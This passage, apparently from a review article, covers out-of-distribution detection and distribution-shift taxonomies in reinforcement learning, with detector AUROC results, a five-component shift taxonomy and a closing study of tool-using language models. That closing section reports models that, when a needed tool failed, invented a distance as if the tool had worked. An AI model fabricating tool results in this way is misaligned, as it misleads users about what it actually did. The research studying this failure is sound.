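For the fault with no effect, both groups now score 4, 5 and 6. The faulty episode scores higher in three of the nine pairs, lower in three and the same in three, so the AUROC is 0.5. For the fault that adds 1.5, the faulty episodes score 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, and the fault-free ones score 4, 5 and 6. The faulty episode scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

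It isn't 1 because the calculation compares all pairs, including the 5.5 at step 4 and the clean 6 at step 6. Drift no longer creates a false detection, but it still adds noise. This is probably why adjusting each score for its usual value at that step raised ACTI's matched-time AUROC by 0.009.

The twin episodes match in time but not always in state. If researchers add a sensor fault to a recording, the two episodes are identical apart from the fault. If the fault occurs during the run, the agent responds to it and the episodes diverge. A faulty lander may still be descending when its twin has landed, so a high score could reflect the different stage of flight rather than the fault.

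### How much the scores changed

*OOD-RL-Bench* reports results for eight detectors on the moon-landing task, using one trained policy and 20 test episodes for each of the nine faults. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins a third of the way through. The researchers also scored clean episodes in which they labelled the later steps "anomalous" despite the absence of any fault:

| Detector | AUROC within episodes | AUROC on falsely labelled clean episodes | Matched-time AUROC |
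|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.539 |
| PEDM | 0.935 | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.874 |

The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Most of its apparent performance came from separating early steps from late ones, while PEDM still performed well when times were matched. Drift can also lower a detector's result. A detector that estimates how common a state is scored 0.376 on the falsely labelled clean episodes because its anomaly scores tended to fall over time. It ranked third when times were matched.

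A simpler correction subtracts the clean-episode AUROC from the original AUROC and adds 0.5. The benchmark reports the result only as a diagnostic. The correction can penalise good detectors. For example, a detector with a perfect original AUROC of 1 and the Lyapunov detector's clean-episode AUROC of 0.812 would score 0.688.

The ACTI study applied matched-time evaluation more widely, in six simulated environments: a moon lander, a two-link swinging arm, three walking or running robots and a small version of the video game Breakout. The researchers trained ten policies in each and compared 15 detectors. Eight of these, including PEDM and ACTI itself, significantly separated later steps from earlier ones in episodes with no fault.

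ACTI compares a forward model, which predicts the next state, with a reverse model, which works back from the next state to the previous one. Both use the agent's action:

iₜ = log q_forward(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) − log q_reverse(sₜ|sₜ₊₁,aₜ)

The detector measures how far iₜ lies from its usual value at that step, in standard deviations, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Its average matched-time AUROC was 0.958, the highest of the 15, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But a version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms roughly two steps sooner. Comparing the forward and reverse models therefore had no measurable benefit, and the study recommends the simpler version.

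Including actions also helped only a little. In a pilot with one policy and comparisons within episodes, it seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. In the main study, the gain was 0.010, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.011. The main study both matched times and used more policies, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to matched times alone. The policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the action added little information. Averaging over 20 steps helped more, with a gain of 0.040 at the middle severity level.

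These tests cover much less than the study's definition of OOD does. The main results cover noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the range of readings, and a stuck actuator. Of these, only the stuck actuator affects the agent during the run. The main results exclude changes to the environment's physics because such changes didn't meet the study's requirements in all six environments.

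These requirements did reduce one kind of bias. The researchers chose fault severities by measuring their effects on the data before testing any detectors, and left out faults whose effects they couldn't control. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 24 entered the main comparison. Another 15 qualified for separate tests, where ACTI did less well on some faults. When readings arrived late, for example, its AUROC was about 0.68 on the moon lander and Breakout.

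Emil Mittag, Richard Dazeley and Peter Vamplew wrote both the benchmark and the ACTI study, so the study is not an independent check of the benchmark. However, they fixed their three main comparisons in advance and reported that the idea behind their own detector brought no clear gain. Another group, Haider and colleagues, found earlier evidence of drift in 2023. In their tests, an AUROC of 0.23 on cart-pole came from high scores for the normal start of each episode.

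### Problems of terminology and problems of design

Clearer terms would resolve some of these discrepancies. The dropout detector's scores of 0.877 and 0.376 on Ant are both valid, and a reader only needs to know that one is for detecting rare states and the other for detecting changed parameters. Clearer terms would not have corrected the Lyapunov detector's score of 0.901, because that error came from comparing late steps with early ones.

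Matched-time evaluation also requires a definition of an anomaly, because it measures only how a detector responds to differences caused by the added fault. If a detector correctly flagged rare states that occur equally in the clean and faulty episodes, its matched-time AUROC would be 0.5, even though Prashant and colleagues would count these as state-based OOD detections. Testing for their kind of OOD requires comparing rare states with familiar ones.

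Detection delay also depends on the choice of threshold. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had the best matched-time AUROC but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. The ACTI study used a threshold that about 5% of normal steps exceed, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The faults and environments also differed, but the threshold probably explains much of the reduction in delay. If false alarms occurred independently in 5% of steps, the first would come after about 20 steps on average, even without a fault. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which would make this wait longer.

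Score drift may also explain why the detector in *DEEDEE* scored as well on minor faults as on severe ones. The detector uses only the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how closely the latest reading resembles the others. *DEEDEE* tests it on two robot arms with five kinds of fault, each in a minor and a severe version. The minor faults changed the original values by about 1%, so they should have been much harder to detect. But the AUROC was the same to two decimal places in seven of the ten comparisons, and higher for the minor fault in the other three.

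The paper suggests that different anomalies may affect trajectories in similar ways, but the detector may also be responding mainly to time. An arm's average position changes as it moves towards its target, with or without a fault, and the labels also change partway through the episode. The evidence is mixed. DEXTER, the 2024 detector on which DEEDEE builds, did not separate early from late steps in the ACTI study's clean episodes, but that study used neither of these arms and did not include DEEDEE. Running DEEDEE on clean episodes of the same two tasks, with the later steps falsely labelled as anomalous, would show how much of its score comes from drift over time.

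## A shift named by what changed and when, 2026

The term "OOD" can refer to a change in an agent's situation, to when the change happens, or to the unusual data that result. In their 2026 taxonomy, Wibowo and colleagues separate these by asking which part of the interaction changed, when it changed and what effects followed. They define the shift by the first two answers only, and count a strange reading or a drop in reward as an effect.

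### One step, five components

They start from a single step of the agent's loop, with state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of these five quantities into five factors:

p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) × p(o|s) × p(a|s,o) × p(s′|s,o,a) × p(r|s,o,a,s′)

Two assumptions simplify this. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so o drops out of the fourth factor. The reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, so o drops out of the fifth as well:

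p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) × p(o|s) × p(a|s,o) × p(s′|s,a) × p(r|s,a,s′)

For example, a camera's picture of the pole affects how the pole falls only through the push the agent chooses after receiving it.

Each factor gives one component that can change. At the start of an episode, the first factor, p(s), is the distribution of starting states. At every later step, s is the s′ of the previous step, so the dynamics and the agent's earlier actions have already determined it. Wibowo and colleagues therefore restrict the first component to the distribution of starting states, p(s₀).

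| Component | Factor | Change to the balanced pole |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | p(s₀) | Larger starting angle |
| Observation mechanism | p(o\|s) | Sensor noise |
| Policy implementation | p(a\|s,o), for a given trained policy | None of the six |
| Transition dynamics | p(s′\|s,a) | Stronger gravity, and the weak motor if a is the command |
| Reward mechanism | p(r\|s,a,s′) | Different reward |

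The larger starting angle and the different reward fit neither of the two kinds of anomaly defined in 2024, but this scheme covers both changes. The 2021 framework by Haider and colleagues also covered them, but it had no separate component for observations. Of the six changes, only the policy update is missing from the table.

### Three interaction regimes

The second part of the description is the interaction regime:

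- In the **OOD regime**, the change lies between training and deployment. An agent trains with gravity at 9.8 and then works at 14.7.
- In the **non-stationary regime**, the change happens during ongoing interaction. Gravity rises to 14.7 while the agent is still learning.
- In the **combined regime**, both happen. In one study of a real pendulum, data from the machine repeatedly updated the simulator used for training, and the final policy then ran on the machine without further learning.

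A full description of a shift includes the regime and every component that changed. Five components can change in 31 combinations, so three regimes give 93 kinds of shift, without counting differences in the size of the change. A method that has passed one test of "distribution shift" has been tested on only one of these kinds.

Many detection tests are hard to classify. In Danesh and Fern's tests, a fault begins partway through a run of an agent that has finished training. Under the formal definitions, this seems to be the combined regime, because the faulty conditions differ both from training and from the earlier part of the same run. But in their classification of published studies, Wibowo and colleagues use "non-stationary" only where learning continues after the change.

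### Why a policy update is not a shift

A policy update changes p(a|s,o), so it changes the joint distribution. Wibowo and colleagues don't count this as a shift, because they compare the distributions before and after with the policy parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) held fixed. They write the policy as π with subscripts θ and I, where I stands for the implementation, such as the chip or the numerical precision. A change in I does count as a shift.

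Suppose the pole-balancing network estimates a value of 90.2 for pushing left and 90.4 for pushing right, so the agent pushes right. An engineer then moves the network to a cheaper chip that rounds values to whole numbers. Both values become 90, and the program breaks the tie by taking the first option, left. This is a policy-implementation shift. If further training had instead raised the value of pushing left to 90.6, the agent would also have pushed left, but there would have been no shift.

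The rule makes sense for a study of robustness. Without it, every learning step would be a shift, and an agent that learned to balance the pole in an unchanged simulator would count as robust to thousands of shifts.

The same reasoning applies to the environment. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent's observations change constantly without any shift in the environment. A shift occurs if the obstacles start moving two cells per step.

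Wibowo and colleagues' definition of distributional shift excludes the most common meaning of the phrase in offline learning, which is the gap between the logged data and a new policy's behaviour. They treat that gap as a consequence of learning and leave its place in their framework to future work.

### What the mirrored camera hides

The earlier example of the mirrored camera shows why the definition includes the true state. Its joint probabilities before and after the shift are:

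| True side and camera report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left, reported as "left" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left, reported as "right" | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right, reported as "left" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right, reported as "right" | 0.3 | 0 |
| All reports of "left" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last row, which is all the agent can learn from its first observation, has not changed. The rows above it have all changed, so this is a distributional shift in two components, the starting states and the observation mechanism.

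Two changes that cancel in the observations still change the full joint distribution, because each factor can be recovered from it. The probability of starting on the left is the sum of the first two rows, which falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Dividing the first row by that sum gives the probability of a correct report on the left, which falls from 1 to 0. A factor cannot be recovered only for situations that never occur, since no data exist for them.

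The agent's movements can reveal the change, as the example's source points out, but they may not identify it. Suppose there are only two cells, and the agent moves right when the camera reports "left" and stays put when it reports "right". Before the shift, the second report is always "right". After the shift, an agent that starts on the right gets the report "left", pushes against the end wall and gets "left" again. The second report is now "left" 70% of the time, so something is clearly wrong.

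A dead motor would give the same record. With a working camera and the old starting probabilities, an agent that starts on the left would get the report "left", try to move right, fail and get "left" again, also 70% of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, the agent would have to try something its policy never does, such as moving left after a report of "left". That would change the report if the camera were mirrored, but not if the motor were dead.

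The taxonomy therefore helps a researcher who made the change and so knows what it was. Wibowo and colleagues say that identifying the changed component from data is an open problem.

### Five shifts in one grid world

To compare the components, they built a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a target. The agent receives a small view centred on its own position. They trained three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action and reuses stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which learn a policy from recent runs. After episode 250 of 400 they changed one component and let learning continue. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher being better, and average five runs:

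| Component | Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | The view shifts by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | The program rounds action scores before choosing | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | The obstacles move one cell per step | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
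| Reward | Moving costs more, and collisions and the target count for less | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN coped best with the moving obstacles, which were the worst change for the other two. It would have ranked first by a wide margin in a test of that change alone, and last in a test of new starting positions.

The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Results varied a lot between runs, and several differences between algorithms are small by comparison. PPO was also still improving when the shift happened. Its success rate averaged 0.733 just before the camera view moved and 0.756 afterwards, so its continued learning probably offset some of the harm from the shift.

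The reward row has another problem, because the scores are based on how often the agent reaches the target. Originally, each move carried a penalty of 0.0001 and reaching the target gave a reward of 10. After the change, the penalty was 0.1 and the reward was 1, so an agent 20 steps away would receive a total of about −1 for reaching the target. A lower success rate may partly reflect this weaker incentive.

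### The shift adaptation score

The figures in the table are values of the shift adaptation score (SAS), which combines the average performance around the shift, the final performance and the time to recover. For DQN with moving obstacles, the success rate averaged 0.958 over the 50 episodes before the shift and 0.804 over the 150 after it. It fell to a minimum of 0.660 and ended at 0.912. Recovery to the target of 0.90 took 91 episodes on average, counting any run that failed to recover as 150. The calculation has four steps:

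1. Move the later average part of the way towards the earlier one: 0.804 + (0.196/1.196) × 0.154 = 0.829. Here 0.196 is the distance of the later average from 1, and 0.154 is the fall in the average.
2. Combine this with the final performance: √(0.829 × 0.912) = 0.870.
3. Calculate the penalty for slow recovery. The gain from the minimum to the end is 0.252, so the penalty is 1 + (91/150) × (1 − 0.252) × (1 − 0.912) = 1.040.
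4. Divide: 0.870/1.040 = 0.836.

Wibowo and colleagues report 0.837, which is the average of the five runs' separate scores.

The first step can give a higher score to an agent that lost far more performance after the shift. Suppose two agents both have a constant success rate of 0.6 after a shift and never reach 0.90. If one had a rate of 0.9 before the shift and the other 0.65, their scores are 0.46 and 0.43. A higher success rate before the shift thus raises the SAS, so it is risky to read the SAS as a measure of robustness without the underlying figures. Its designers recommend reporting those figures alongside it.

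They also report the immediate impact of each shift, which is the difference between the last success rate before it and the first one after. In this experiment, that difference gives almost no information about how severe the first effects were, because the success rate is a moving average over the last 50 episodes and a single failure can lower it by at most 1/50 = 0.02. DQN's figure for the new starting positions is −0.020, the worst possible value, and all the other figures are between −0.02 and 0.004.

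### Evidence from two benchmarks

The grid results cover changes during learning. For changes between training and testing, Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed two existing benchmarks.

Robust-Gymnasium, published by Gu and colleagues in 2025, adds disturbances to standard tasks. In one test, PPO controlled a simulated running figure and earned 5,751 without noise. Random noise of two sizes changed the result as follows:

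| Where the noise was | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, during testing | 901 (84% lower) | 616 (89% lower) |
| Actions, during testing | 3,790 (34% lower) | 3,072 (47% lower) |
| Rewards, during training only | 6,812 (18% higher) | 6,351 (10% higher) |

The first two rows suggest that this agent tolerates unreliable actions better than unreliable readings. However, a standard deviation of 0.10 may be a large error for a joint sensor and a small one for a motor, so the two disturbances may not be equally strong. The last row instead compares agents that were trained with different rewards and tested without noise.

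RL-ViGen, by Yuan and colleagues (2023), tests agents that act based on images. With a simulated robot hand, the method PIE-G lost 30% of its success rate under the harder colour changes and 81% under the harder camera changes. Another method, SGQN, lost 64% and 43% respectively, so it was more affected than PIE-G by the colour changes but less affected by the camera changes. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had to read the training performance off published graphs.

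Naming the component that changed is not enough to predict the result either. The taxonomy classes changes in weather and in road layout as shifts in the initial state. But in a driving simulator, a method called SVEA scored about 90 points in its training conditions, 98 in mildly different weather and 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts.

### The missing tests of the observation mechanism

They also classified 11 published studies of methods for robustness or adaptation. Seven changed the initial state, seven changed the dynamics and one changed the reward; some changed two of these. None changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

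This looks surprising, because detection papers have tested noisy and broken sensors since at least 2021. One explanation is that the list of 11, which Wibowo and colleagues describe as illustrative, leaves out the detection papers discussed in earlier sections. The benchmarks in the same paper do test sensor noise and camera position, so the gap is only in the list.

The other explanation is how they class visual changes. Under the taxonomy, painting the walls a darker colour before the episode changes the initial state, dimming the lamp during it changes the transition dynamics, and putting a dark filter over the lens changes the observation mechanism. An agent could receive nearly the same darker images in all three cases. One of the 11 studies changed background colours, and it counts as a test of the initial state because the camera still worked as before. By the 2024 definitions, new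 wall colours would be a sensory anomaly because they change the observations but not the dynamics.

This classification depends on what "state" includes. If the state of a maze is only the agent's position, moving a wall changes the dynamics, because "go up" now fails in a cell where it used to work. If the state also includes a map of the walls, moving a wall changes only the initial state. Wibowo and colleagues use the second description for mazes and road layouts, and say that their classifications follow the state representation they adopted. But one could equally include gravity in the state, and then stronger gravity would be a change in the initial state too. Two researchers therefore need to agree on the state before they can expect to agree on which component changed.

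Some sensor tests fit the factor p(o|s) poorly. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* includes a fault in which readings arrive up to ten steps late. A late reading depends on an earlier state, so p(o|s) can't describe it unless the current state also contains the recent past. In the same study, the researchers add sensor noise only to recordings. The noise never reaches the agent, so strictly speaking the agent's interaction with the environment has no shift.

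### Where a weak motor belongs

Suppose the agent commands a push of 10 and the motor delivers 7. If a is the command, the policy still chooses the same action in the same situation, but that action has a smaller effect, so p(s′|s,a) has changed. If a is the delivered force, a push of 7 moves the cart as it would have before, but the frequency of such pushes has changed. This affects p(a|s,o) and looks like a policy-implementation shift.

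Wibowo and colleagues use a inconsistently. When they derive the factors, they describe a as the executed action and list "hardware execution" among the possible changes in policy implementation. When they discuss Robust-Gymnasium, however, a is the action before noise is added, and they class noisy actions as a shift in transition dynamics. If a weak motor is classed the same way, the command marks the boundary between implementation and dynamics, so a rounding error before the command leaves the computer affects the implementation, and a fault in the motor affects the dynamics.

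The other recent papers mostly reach the same answer under different names:

| Work | Where a weak motor would belong |
|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues (2023) | A semantic anomaly, and OOD if severe |
| Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) | A semantic anomaly |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | A disturbance to executed actions, separate from disturbances to the environment |
| Prashant and colleagues (2025) | Environment-based OOD execution |
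| ACTI study (2026) | "Dynamics scaling" for a change in motor strength, but an action execution fault for a stuck motor |
| Wibowo and colleagues (2026) | Transition dynamics, if treated like noisy actions |

Calling a motor fault a change in dynamics seems best for an agent that records its own commands. In the ACTI study's stuck-motor test, the detector also receives the commanded action rather than the executed one, as it would from ordinary logs. A separate name for motor faults is still useful for repairs, because a technician can replace a motor but can't change gravity.

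### Novelty, anomaly and adoption

Wibowo and colleagues do not define "novelty" or "anomaly". Their definition of a shift nevertheless settles several cases in which other authors use these words:

| Case | A distributional shift? |
|---|---|
| A state the agent has rarely visited, as in exploration research | No, if the environment works as before |
| A rare reading from a normally working sensor | No |
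| A lasting change in how the environment works, as in NovGrid | Yes, usually non-stationary |
| A sensor that sticks from now on | Yes, in the observation mechanism |
| A sensor that sticks for one step and recovers | Yes, but it would need two shifts, one in each direction |

The first two rows cover much of what a detector finds in practice. An unusual case can occur without any shift, and someone may still want an alarm for it. The taxonomy can't replace the term "anomaly" here, because it classifies causes and an anomaly detector starts from data.

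It is too early to tell whether other researchers will adopt this taxonomy. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a July conference paper, divide shifts differently and do not cite the taxonomy. This is weak evidence about its reception, because they probably wrote most of their paper before it appeared.

### Shifts for language models that use tools

Lv and colleagues study language models that answer questions by calling software tools, for example to look up a telephone number or calculate a distance. They distinguish four kinds of shift:

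- A **query shift** changes what users ask or how they phrase it.
- An **action shift** changes the available tools, their names or what they do.
- An **observation shift** changes what comes back from a tool, such as the format of a reply or an error message.
- A **domain shift** changes all three together but keeps the underlying steps of the task.

These kinds of shift do not match the five components one to one. Lv and colleagues call it an action shift when a ticket tool applies a discount factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5, but under the taxonomy this is a change in dynamics, because the same call now has a different result. They class both a reply in a new format and a tool that has stopped working as observation shifts. Under the taxonomy, the new format belongs to the observation mechanism, and the broken tool is closer to the dynamics. A newly added tool has no obvious place among the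 five components because it enlarges the set of actions, though the 2021 framework did list the action set as something that can change.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate correct example runs, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in the right format. Both versions trained on the same kind of tasks with 12 tools and then faced altered ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training, with tests on several tools averaged:

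| Shift | Test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Familiar conditions | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Query | The question is buried in irrelevant text | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Action | A familiar tool's description now forbids its old use | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Action | Tools depend on each other in the reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Observation | A tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Observation | An error message names a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
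| Domain | Place lookups become medical registration | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Reinforcement learning did better on most of the tests, and its advantage was largest when an error message explained what to do. But it was clearly worse when the question contained irrelevant text. The claim that it is "more robust to distribution shift" would therefore hold for most of these tests but not for this one, which is among the most ordinary. Both versions failed when the order of the tools was reversed, often following the order from training even though the new instructions stated the change.

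When a necessary tool failed and had no alternative, the supervised model almost never refused to answer and typically invented a distance as if the tool had worked. The other model often recognised the failure and sometimes refused, but in one example it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues suggest that this model learned to complete every task because it was rewarded for correct answers and every training task had a solution.

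The tools were simulated, so the researchers also replaced the distance tool with a real route-planning service and retrained both versions. The overall patterns were the same. The tests cover only one small model and a narrow set of tasks, so the percentages may not hold for larger agents.

To fix this, they altered 30% of the supervised training examples. Some now contained unexpected replies from tools, some contained failures that called for a refusal, and others had reworded tool names and descriptions. Training on all three kinds raised the refusal rate after an unrecoverable failure from 0.2% to 99.6%. With only the unexpected replies, the loss of accuracy when an error message named another tool fell from 45.3% to 3.2%, but the refusal rate was only 1.7%. Learning to follow a redirection had hardly helped the model refuse impossible tasks, although both tests began with an error message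 from a tool.
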